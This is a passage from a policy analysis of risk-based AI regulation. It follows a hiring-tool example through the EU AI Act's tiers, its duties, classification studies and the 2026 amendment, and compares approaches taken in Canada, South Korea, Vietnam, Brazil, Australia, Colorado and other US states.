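Kaminski collects several other arguments that legal scholars make for ex ante rules, besides the difficulty and expense of proving in court what an opaque system did. Some harms take years to appear, and others are spread thinly over many people. If a pricing tool overcharged a million customers by €5 each, the total loss would be €5 million, but no customer would have much reason to sue. Judges who hear one dispute at a time are badly placed to settle questions for a whole society, such as how much efficiency to give up for fairness. A specialised agency could also build up the necessary technical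 expertise.

These are good reasons to make some rules in advance, but most of them also apply to a law without tiers. Putting a system in a lower tier does not make it easier to understand, and someone it injures still has to pay for an expert. The scholars Kaminski cites also favour different approaches. Andrew Tutt proposed a licensing agency for algorithms, modelled on the American drug regulator, and Andrew Selbst has concentrated on impact assessments. Michael Guihot, Anne Matthew and Nicolas Suzor did call for regulators to sort uses of AI by level of risk.

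The Commission treated the timing of checks separately from the choice between risk tiers and uniform duties. It considered whether authorities should check systems before sale, afterwards or both, and chose both. It then included the same checks in the tiered options (3 and 3+) and the uniform option (4), so the case for acting early was not a reason to prefer either approach.

The case for tiers also assumes that regulating every system strictly would cost too much and that officials can tell in advance which uses are dangerous. The cost estimates support the first assumption. The second is harder to reconcile with part of the usual case for early rules, that AI can fail in ways its programmers did not foresee, because lawmakers drawing up a list of dangerous uses are unlikely to foresee those failures any better. Harm spread across many people is also easy to underrate, because each victim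 loses little. The Commission's criteria reduce this problem by including the number of people affected, but they do not specify how many small losses equal one serious injury.

### The legal reasons

The principle of proportionality gave the Commission a reason to avoid strict rules for all AI. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not go further than necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Mahler (2021), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, argues that the risk-based approach was mainly meant to keep the law proportionate rather than to manage risk. The impact assessment fits this reading, since officials rejected the option they thought would protect people best partly because they considered it disproportionate. But they found the other four options proportionate, including the voluntary label and separate laws, so proportionality was a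 reason to reject uniform duties but did not require tiers.

The EU also needed a legal power to act. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between countries. Some national governments were already considering their own AI rules. The first recital in the European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021) describes the proposal's purpose as improving the internal market and mentions preventing national restrictions on AI.

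This legal basis helps explain why a risk-based law also covers systems on which it imposes no requirements. If the EU law had ignored them, each country could have written its own rules. Under the proposal, low-risk systems would be largely shielded from national rules, which made the lowest tier valuable to companies. Option 4 would also have prevented conflicting national laws, so Article 114 better explains why the Commission wanted one European law than why it wanted tiers.

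Product safety law better explains the form of the tiers. The EU already had a standard method for regulating toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and manufacturers show that they comply before they sell. Some products need a check by an outside body, while manufacturers can check others themselves. The Commission used this division for AI in physical products, so AI would be high-risk if it served as a safety component in a product that already needed an outside check.

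There was no such division for hiring tools, credit scoring and other software that mainly threatens people's rights, so officials wrote the separate list of uses. They considered limiting product-style checks to physical safety. Providers of the other systems would then have had to supply documentation and information, and the organisations using them would have had more responsibility for managing risk. Officials rejected this because a system's design can affect rights as well as safety, and existing law had gaps in what it required of developers. As a result, the software company in the hiring example would face much the same requirements as a company that makes AI for lifts.

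### The political reasons

Tiers also allowed politicians to promise protection and economic growth together, because a tiered law could ban a few practices and leave most companies alone. The Commission wanted both. It reported that the share of companies using AI at scale was 16 percent lower in the EU than in the United States, and it hoped that trust in European AI would increase demand.

In the public consultation on the White Paper, which drew 1,215 contributions, 42.5 percent of respondents wanted to limit new requirements to high-risk AI and 30.6 percent had doubts. Small and medium-sized businesses favoured the limit by 51 percent to 21, and most large companies also supported it. Among civil society organisations, opponents outnumbered supporters. The think tank cep, which had worried about vague definitions, welcomed the limit in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020)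 as a way to avoid the harm of strict regulation, but still found "high-risk" too imprecise.

The top tier included only some of the bans that more than 60 campaigning organisations had requested. The Commission agreed to prohibit social scoring but refused to ban predictive policing or AI in border control, arguing that safeguards could make such systems acceptable. It proposed to prohibit only some uses of facial recognition and similar identification in public spaces, although 55.4 percent of the private citizens who responded had supported a complete ban. This looks like a compromise between business and campaigners, but the published documents do not record any bargaining.

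The legal and economic reasons are far better documented, but most of the documents date from after the Commission had chosen its direction. A Commission draft of January 2020 already included mandatory rules for high-risk AI among its options, and the White Paper adopted them a month later. The detailed comparison of costs came out 14 months after that, so it shows how the Commission defended tiers but is weaker evidence of why it first wanted them. The German pyramid and the product safety laws both existed before the draft, and either could have shaped the original choice. Business support in the consultation, which followed the White Paper, may explain why the Commission kept the high-risk limit but cannot explain why it proposed one.

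## How the EU AI Act sorts systems into tiers, 2021 to 2026

The European Parliament and national governments negotiated over the Commission's proposal for three years and signed the AI Act into law on 13 June 2024. They kept the tiers but increased the number of banned practices from four to eight and added an exemption from the high-risk tier for some systems. They also added separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026 they amended the Act, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties.

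### Classifying the hiring tool

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), companies mostly classify their own systems by working through a series of questions. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) turns these into an online questionnaire that starts with whether the Act applies. The Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and those whose output people use there. It exempts some, such as those used only for military purposes or scientific research.

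The software must also be an AI system, which roughly means that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, instead of only following rules people wrote. The retail chain's hiring tool qualifies because it learned to score applicants from past applications. A simple program that rejects everyone with a gap in employment would not, though it could do applicants just as much harm. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that machine learning counts as AI. They also exclude certain systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that this phrase is still undefined.

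Next comes Article 5, the list of banned practices. The eight original bans, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists them, cover:

- harmful manipulation
- the exploitation of vulnerable people
- social scoring
- some predictions that a person will commit a crime
- the mass collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
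- real-time biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these bans have exceptions. The hiring tool reads written applications and does none of the banned things. If the software company added a feature that judged candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, the feature could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

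A permitted system can be high-risk through product law, under Article 6(1) and Annex I. It must be a product covered by one of about 20 EU laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to check the product. AI that stops lift doors from closing on passengers is a likely example. The hiring tool is not part of any such product.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The annex lists particular uses within each area. Those under employment include analysing and filtering job applications, so the hiring tool is high-risk unless an exception applies.

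Article 6(3) contains that exception, which was not in the Commission's proposal. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also serve one of four limited purposes: carrying out a narrow procedural task, improving work a human has already finished, detecting departures from earlier human decisions without replacing human review, or preparing for an assessment. Software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

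The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. The hiring tool profiles every applicant, so it remains high-risk.

Finally, Article 50 sets transparency duties for some kinds of AI. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The hiring tool only produces scores, so these duties would not apply unless the software company added, say, a chatbot to interview applicants. The tool would then have both transparency and high-risk duties. The Commission presents systems with transparency duties as a separate "limited risk" tier, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) omits this tier because legal scholars have argued that it is not a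 distinct level of risk.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company will have most of the work, and the retail chain will have duties of its own.

| Subject | Software company (provider) | Retail chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manage risks throughout the tool's life | Monitor the tool, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous |
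| Data | Use relevant and representative data, and check them for bias | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it | Assign competent staff with the authority to do so |
| Information | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Follow the instructions, and tell applicants that it uses the tool |
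| Verification | Assess the tool's conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool | None before use |

The software company also needs a quality management system and must report serious incidents to the authorities. It can do the conformity assessment itself, because among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems may need one by an outside body. The retail chain does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Act requires mainly of public bodies and companies that provide public services.

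Article 9 describes how a provider must manage risk. The software company lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. One foreseeable misuse would be accepting every score without reading any applications, as a recruiter might. The company then removes or reduces the risks through better design as far as technically feasible, adds safeguards against those it cannot remove, and gives the retail chain the information and training it needs to handle the rest. If experience with the tool reveals a new risk, the company must repeat the process.

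Any remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act does not define the word, but it requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a company cannot set the passing threshold after seeing the results.

Suppose the software company decides in advance that the tool may wrongly reject at most 3 percent of good candidates, and that the rates for women and men may differ by at most half a percentage point. It then runs the tool on past applications from 5,000 good female and 5,000 good male candidates. The tool wrongly rejects 150 of the women (3 percent) and 100 of the men (2 percent). The overall rate of 2.5 percent is within the limit, but the gap of one percentage point is too wide. After retraining, the tool wrongly rejects 115 women (2.3 percent) and 105 men (2.1 percent), so it passes both tests.

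An inspector can easily check this arithmetic, but not whether 3 percent was a reasonable limit. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The inspector can then compare the company's tests and documents with the standard instead of working out what is acceptable.

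How much this helps depends on the standard. A maximum error rate would give providers a clear limit, but private standards bodies would then be deciding how many wrongful rejections society should tolerate. If the standard only described how a company should choose its maximum, that decision would be left to the company. Providers may ignore the standards, but they must then show in some other way that they comply.

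### Tests of the classification

The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a study by a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, checked this figure against 106 systems from a public library of examples. The systems covered ten business functions, such as marketing, production and human resources. The Act was still under negotiation, so the study used drafts by the Commission, Parliament and national governments.

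They classified 19 systems as high-risk (18 percent) and 44 as low-risk (42 percent), and thought one might be banned. They could not classify the other 42 (40 percent). If all of these were high-risk, the high-risk total would be 61 (58 percent). appliedAI reports that most of the unclear cases could end up in the lower tier, based on its discussions with European institutions.

Human resources was the clearest area, with nine of ten systems high-risk and one unclear. In production, five of nine systems were unclear, and in logistics six of 11. Many of the difficulties came from general terms such as "safety component". For example, software that predicts when a machine will need repair is often not part of the machine, and the researchers could not tell whether it counted as one of its components. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the results, warns that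 some cases were unclear because the descriptions lacked detail, so the law is not the only reason that 40 percent of systems were unclear. It also notes that the study did not consider the Article 6(3) exception.

Another German study, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), applied the Commission's 2021 draft to a national list of AI products and projects. It found that the Act would regulate about 30 percent of them and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. Its sample was not representative either.

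The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, published in 2026, is the largest classification since the Act became law. It covers 2,451 uses of AI, collected from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model helped classify them, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study could not clearly classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk, 147 (26.3 percent) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3 percent) were low-risk. None appeared to offer a banned system.

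The appliedAI Institute's study is compatible with the Commission's estimate, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not hold for German start-ups. The Commission estimated the share of systems that would be high-risk, while the institute counted companies and gave each one the tier of its riskiest product. The start-ups had about four uses of AI each. If each use had an independent 7 percent chance of being high-risk, about 25 percent of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exception, which would lower the high-risk share.

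These studies relied on specialists, whereas Schnitzer and colleagues tested their questionnaire with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, observers watched 11 people each classify an AI system from their own work. Some participants gave wrong answers about the bans because they considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended purpose. Only half of those who later gave feedback felt confident using the questionnaire without help.

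In the second round, 67 people worked alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about Annex I. To answer it, users must know whether any of some 20 product laws requires an outside check of their product. The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it does not show how many people put their system in the wrong tier.

Software can classify some AI systems well if their descriptions are complete. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) gave an automated classifier scenarios that stated each system's domain, input data and intended use. The classifier scored 0.87 for banned systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed cases lower the score. It had trouble separating the two lowest tiers. Companies often have a harder task because their products may have several uses or still be changing.

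### What compliance might cost

No company has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so all cost figures are forecasts. The 2021 study that supported the Commission's impact assessment, quoted by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees and one high-risk product would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on setting up and maintaining compliance. That is more than the €170,000 that the Commission assumed an average AI system costs to develop.

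The estimate covers a small company's first year under the draft law. A medical device manufacturer that already has a quality management system would pay much less, and costs should fall after the first year. The final Act also lets small companies submit simpler documentation. Multiplying the estimate by the number of high-risk systems in Europe would therefore exaggerate the total cost, but the estimate helps explain why a start-up would want to avoid the high-risk tier.

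### Whether the Act is truly risk-based

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow it. According to Ebers, the Act does not properly weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses on thin evidence, as the Commission had acknowledged in 2021. The categories are also closed, so a system's tier depends on whether its use is listed and only partly on how dangerous the system is. Ebers believes the EU can fix much of this through guidelines and careful application, without replacing the Act.

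Gasiola and colleagues partly answer the complaint about benefits. In their reading, legislators weighed the possible harm of each kind of system against its purpose, and then weighed the remaining risk against the burden of regulation. Their main example is the ban on emotion recognition at work. The Act exempts medical and safety uses, which are just as intrusive, because their purpose is more valuable. This shows that lawmakers considered benefits when they wrote the categories. But Ebers's objection still applies to individual systems, because a hiring tool that proved fairer than human recruiters would remain in the high-risk tier.

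Closed categories are easier to defend because measuring each system's risk would be very difficult. Gasiola and colleagues show that companies could interpret every part of the Act's definition of risk to suit themselves, starting with the probability of harm. If the hiring tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error on any one application, the software company could call the risk tiny. But the retail chain receives 10,000 applications a year, so the chance of at least one serious error each year is about 63 percent.

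A company could also estimate the probability of harm only from harms it has observed. This would give it a reason not to collect data, because without data it could report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". They found no official method of calculating risk that would prevent it in either the 2021 impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines.

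Severity is no easier to measure, since there is no common unit for comparing a lost job interview with a loss of privacy. Even if there were, the way of combining severity with probability could change the ranking. One system might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and another a 40 percent chance of causing 5 units. Multiplying gives an expected harm of 1 unit for the first and 2 for the second, so the second seems riskier. But a regulator that started with severity, and examined only systems that could cause more than 100 units of harm, would examine the first and not the second.

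Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act mostly puts the severity of harm ahead of its probability. It bans some practices however rarely they do harm, and Annex III lists uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Probability matters later, when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exception. If they are right, the Act can be risk-based without calculating expected harm, but that doesn't improve the evidence lawmakers used to choose the Annex III list.

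The usual defence of fixed lists is that they give companies legal certainty, which is partly why the Commission refused in 2021 to let providers judge their systems against general criteria. The appliedAI studies support this defence where the list names a use plainly. Almost every human resources system was easy to classify, and a company that sells software to filter job applications can identify its tier without estimating probabilities. Lists provide much less certainty when they use general terms such as "safety component".

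The lists provide certainty, but they are slow to change. The Commission can add a use to Annex III by itself only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation, as would adding a ban.

### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The standards that would explain how to meet them were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce them. The Commission also missed a February deadline for its guidance on classification and released only a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

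The EU therefore amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and national governments followed on 29 June. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
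|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

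The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to grant another delay.

For some systems, the postponement amounts to an exemption, because the high-risk duties will not apply to a model that was on the market before the new start date unless its design changes significantly. If the software company sells one copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

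The new bans cover AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to produce child sexual abuse material. They also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from it and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Ebers's point about closed categories applies here, since "nudification" apps had spread widely before legislators added them to the list.

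Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and wanted the amendment to correct this.

The criticism is fair for the uses listed in Annex III, which the amendment did not change. Its main change to the Article 6(3) exception was to simplify registration. The hiring tool stays in the same tier for the same reasons, and its provider will eventually have nearly the same duties.

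The changes for AI in products go further. Under the new definition, AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans a lift's stops to save energy should now be easier to classify as low-risk. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The new definition addresses one of the terms that confused both appliedAI's researchers and the employees whom Schnitzer and colleagues observed. But a manufacturer still has to know whether product law requires an outside check, the question that most often caused difficulty in the second round of that study.

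## Which countries copied, delayed or dropped risk tiers

Fry writes that Australia, Canada and the United States quickly followed the EU towards risk-based AI rules. Since then, Australia has dropped its plan and Canada's bill has lapsed. Colorado, the American state that went furthest, replaced its law before it took effect. South Korea and Vietnam passed laws with a category for the riskiest systems, while Britain, Japan and India chose lighter approaches.

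| Place | Measure | How it sorts AI | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Four impact levels, set by a questionnaire | In force for federal bodies since 2019 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | "High-impact" uses in ten areas, with separate rules for generative AI and very powerful models | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines suspended for at least a year |
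| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | High, medium and low risk | Passed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 March 2026 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Banned, high-risk and other systems | Senate passed it in December 2024; the lower house had not voted by the end of 2025 |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | "High-impact" systems | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails | High-risk settings | Government dropped the plan in December 2025 |
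| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | "High-risk" systems used in important decisions about people | Legislature replaced it in May 2026; the new duties start on 1 January 2027 |

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's directive took effect two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so it cannot have been copied from the Act. It applies only to federal bodies that automate decisions about people. Before a department automates such a decision, its staff must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

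Some of the questions measure risk. They cover, for example, what the system decides, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them and what data the system uses. Each answer carries points, and the raw score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and testing for bias. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for safeguards, its raw score drops by 15 percent. A final score of up to 25 percent puts the system at Level I, up to 50 percent at Level II, up to 75 percent at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

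Suppose a department wants a tool like the retail chain's to screen its own job applicants, and the tool gets 110 of a possible 200 risk points, or 55 percent. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has enough safeguards, the score falls to 93.5 points, or about 47 percent. The tool is then at Level II and may reject applicants without any human involvement, so good paperwork can remove one of the most important protections.

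Canada's method accounts for each system's safeguards, which the AI Act's fixed list does not. Officials score their own projects, but departments must publish the results.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, six months after the EU adopted the AI Act. Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, describes it as part of an international shift towards risk-based regulation that began with the EU and Colorado. The Korean law borrows the idea of listing sensitive uses, which according to Digital Today fall into ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loan screening, transport, public services and education. The government's decree adds further criteria for deciding whether a system in one of these areas is high-impact.

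The duties also resemble those in the EU's AI Act. A company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, keep documents, arrange human oversight and be able to explain the results. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the law has a separate safety article for "high-performance" AI, so one system can fall under both sets of rules.

But South Korea left out much of what makes the EU's version strict. Its law has no list of banned practices, and a company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), compared with €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the EU's high-risk duties. Under the Korean law, a company that neglects its high-impact duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem.

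The government has also postponed most enforcement. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised at least a year without fines in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, to give companies time to adjust. Officials told reporters that they might extend this period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry rejected some companies' calls to suspend the duties themselves.

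An article from the IAPP argues that the decree neutralises the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the law's main oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which suggests more interest in growth than in supervision. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the government presented the law as a way to reach its goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

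The law has not been easy to apply, despite its light penalties. Start-ups complained on its first day that the wording was vague. In November 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported continuing confusion over which systems are high-impact and which company owes which duties. In the hiring example, it may be unclear whether the retail chain is a regulated AI business or a customer of one. The AI Act leaves less doubt of this kind because it gives deployers their own duties.

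The government plans to amend the law rather than drop it. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the strategy committee decided on 6 November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover.

### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's law comes closer to the EU's structure. A system is high-risk if it could seriously damage life, health or people's lawful rights, and medium-risk if it could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Everything else is low-risk. The medium tier resembles the group of systems covered by the AI Act's transparency duties. Providers classify their own systems and notify the authorities of any that are high- or medium-risk.

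Vietnam's definition of high risk includes harm to national interests and national security, whereas the AI Act's high-risk tier covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A government more worried about threats to the state than about unfair treatment of job applicants could therefore use the same three-tier system. Vietnam also bans certain acts in a separate article instead of creating a top tier of unacceptable systems.

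Brazil's bill keeps that top tier, which it calls excessive risk, and lists hiring among its high-risk uses. The Senate's version would let regulators add uses to the list, with fewer limits than the European Commission faces. It would also give people affected by AI enforceable rights. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais per violation, or 2 percent of a company's Brazilian revenue.

### What Canada and Australia gave up

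In June 2022 the Canadian government proposed to extend risk-based rules from its own departments to private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but it left the government to define that term later. Companies disliked the uncertainty. Civil society groups objected that the government had written the bill without consulting the public and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also oversee it. In late 2023 the minister proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in employment.

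The bill failed, along with every other government bill still in progress, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and suspended Parliament. The next government could have revived it, but its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits of AI.

Australia never got as far as a bill. In September 2024 its industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The guardrails would have applied to both developers and deployers, as the EU's rules do. The government considered defining high risk by general principles, such as the severity and extent of possible harm, rather than only by a list.

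In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked for gaps in existing law. The government dropped them in its National AI Plan that December. Ministers said they would build on existing laws and set up an AI Safety Institute to watch for new dangers. Husic, by then out of the cabinet, kept calling for a dedicated AI law. The government decided that the case for new duties was too weak to justify the cost, but it did not conclude that ranking AI by risk was impossible. The European Commission used similar reasoning when it exempted most AI from its own rules.

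### Colorado's reversal

Colorado's 2024 law was the closest American equivalent to the AI Act. It covered high-risk systems used in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. In the hiring example, the retail chain would have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments.

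Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). In a letter to legislators, he criticised the law's "complex compliance regime" (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, soon promised to revise it.

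Talks between companies and consumer groups failed twice in 2025. In August the legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying it had become impossible to find a solution "that works for everyone". Representative Brianna Titone, who withdrew as a sponsor, blamed large technology companies that did not want any liability. In a brief quoted by the IAPP, consumer and labour groups had similarly accused technology and venture capital firms of repeatedly changing their demands.

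In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

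According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) instead requires developers to give deployers technical documentation. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

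If the retail chain operated entirely in Colorado, it would have to give a description to each of the 9,000 applicants it rejects a year. If one in 20 asked for a human review, recruiters would have 450 applications to reconsider. Nobody would have to study beforehand whether the tool was biased against women, though existing discrimination law would still apply. The replacement law therefore moves most of the protection from before the decision to after it. It still sorts partly by risk, since it covers only decisions with serious consequences.

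Colorado's law still has a fairly wide reach. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares it with California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day and cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement. If a recruiter with the authority to overrule the tool properly reviewed every application, California's rules would not apply to the chain, but Colorado's would if the tool's score affected the outcome.

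Rodriguez told News From The States that he was unhappy with the narrower bill, which he described as a response to the Trump administration's different direction on AI. The sponsors also said that repeal would make the xAI lawsuit pointless, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Federal pressure probably helped the bill pass quickly, but it can't explain why the governor already wanted changes when he signed the original law, eight months before Donald Trump returned to office.

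Company lobbying better explains the two years of delay, though it doesn't mean companies wrote the final text alone. Polis had appointed a working group that included labour representatives, and KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) quotes a union official who called the result "a good first step". The privacy group EPIC is more critical, because many industries are exempt and individuals cannot sue under the new law.

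The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. In the interim draft, the attorney general kept the start date of 1 January 2027 but promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

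In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI similar to Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, saying it would burden companies and lead to job losses. California took a different approach with a 2025 law that puts duties on the companies developing the most powerful models.

### Risk management without a legal duty

Most American companies that formally manage AI risks do so voluntarily. The best-known guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the hiring tool, the software company would put someone in charge of the tool's risks, identify who could be harmed, test how often the tool wrongly rejects good candidates, and then decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw it.

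The framework has no risk tiers and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two companies could both follow it faithfully and set very different limits on wrongful rejections. It is a nearly pure example of Kaminski's enterprise risk management.

A law can give such a framework legal force. Colorado's 2024 law would have helped companies that followed NIST's guidance or a comparable standard defend themselves in some cases, but its repeal removed that incentive. The framework's content is also subject to political pressure. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

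### How American states discuss AI

Many more American states discuss the risks of AI than have risk-based AI laws. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for official AI committees in all 50 states. They found 31, 18 of which had published reports. They scored each report's coverage of the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. A report received 0 points for not mentioning a subject, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion, so each subject could receive up to 36 points across the 18 reports.

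The reports gave more attention to benefits than to risks. In government services, they scored 30 points for benefits and 21 for risks. In health they scored 23 and 17, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Fifteen of the 18 committees listed responsible governance as an aim, but few reports discussed slowing the adoption of AI or refusing to use it. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the committees treated governance only as risk mitigation. On biased algorithms, for example, committees tended to recommend risk assessments and did not ask whether a system built on unequal policing or housing could be repaired.

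The committees also had a narrow idea of which risks matter. Half of their reports mentioned AI that works worse for some groups, compared with 17 percent of the research literature used for comparison. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48 percent of that literature. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the literature for its lists of AI risks, while the committees' reports had other purposes.

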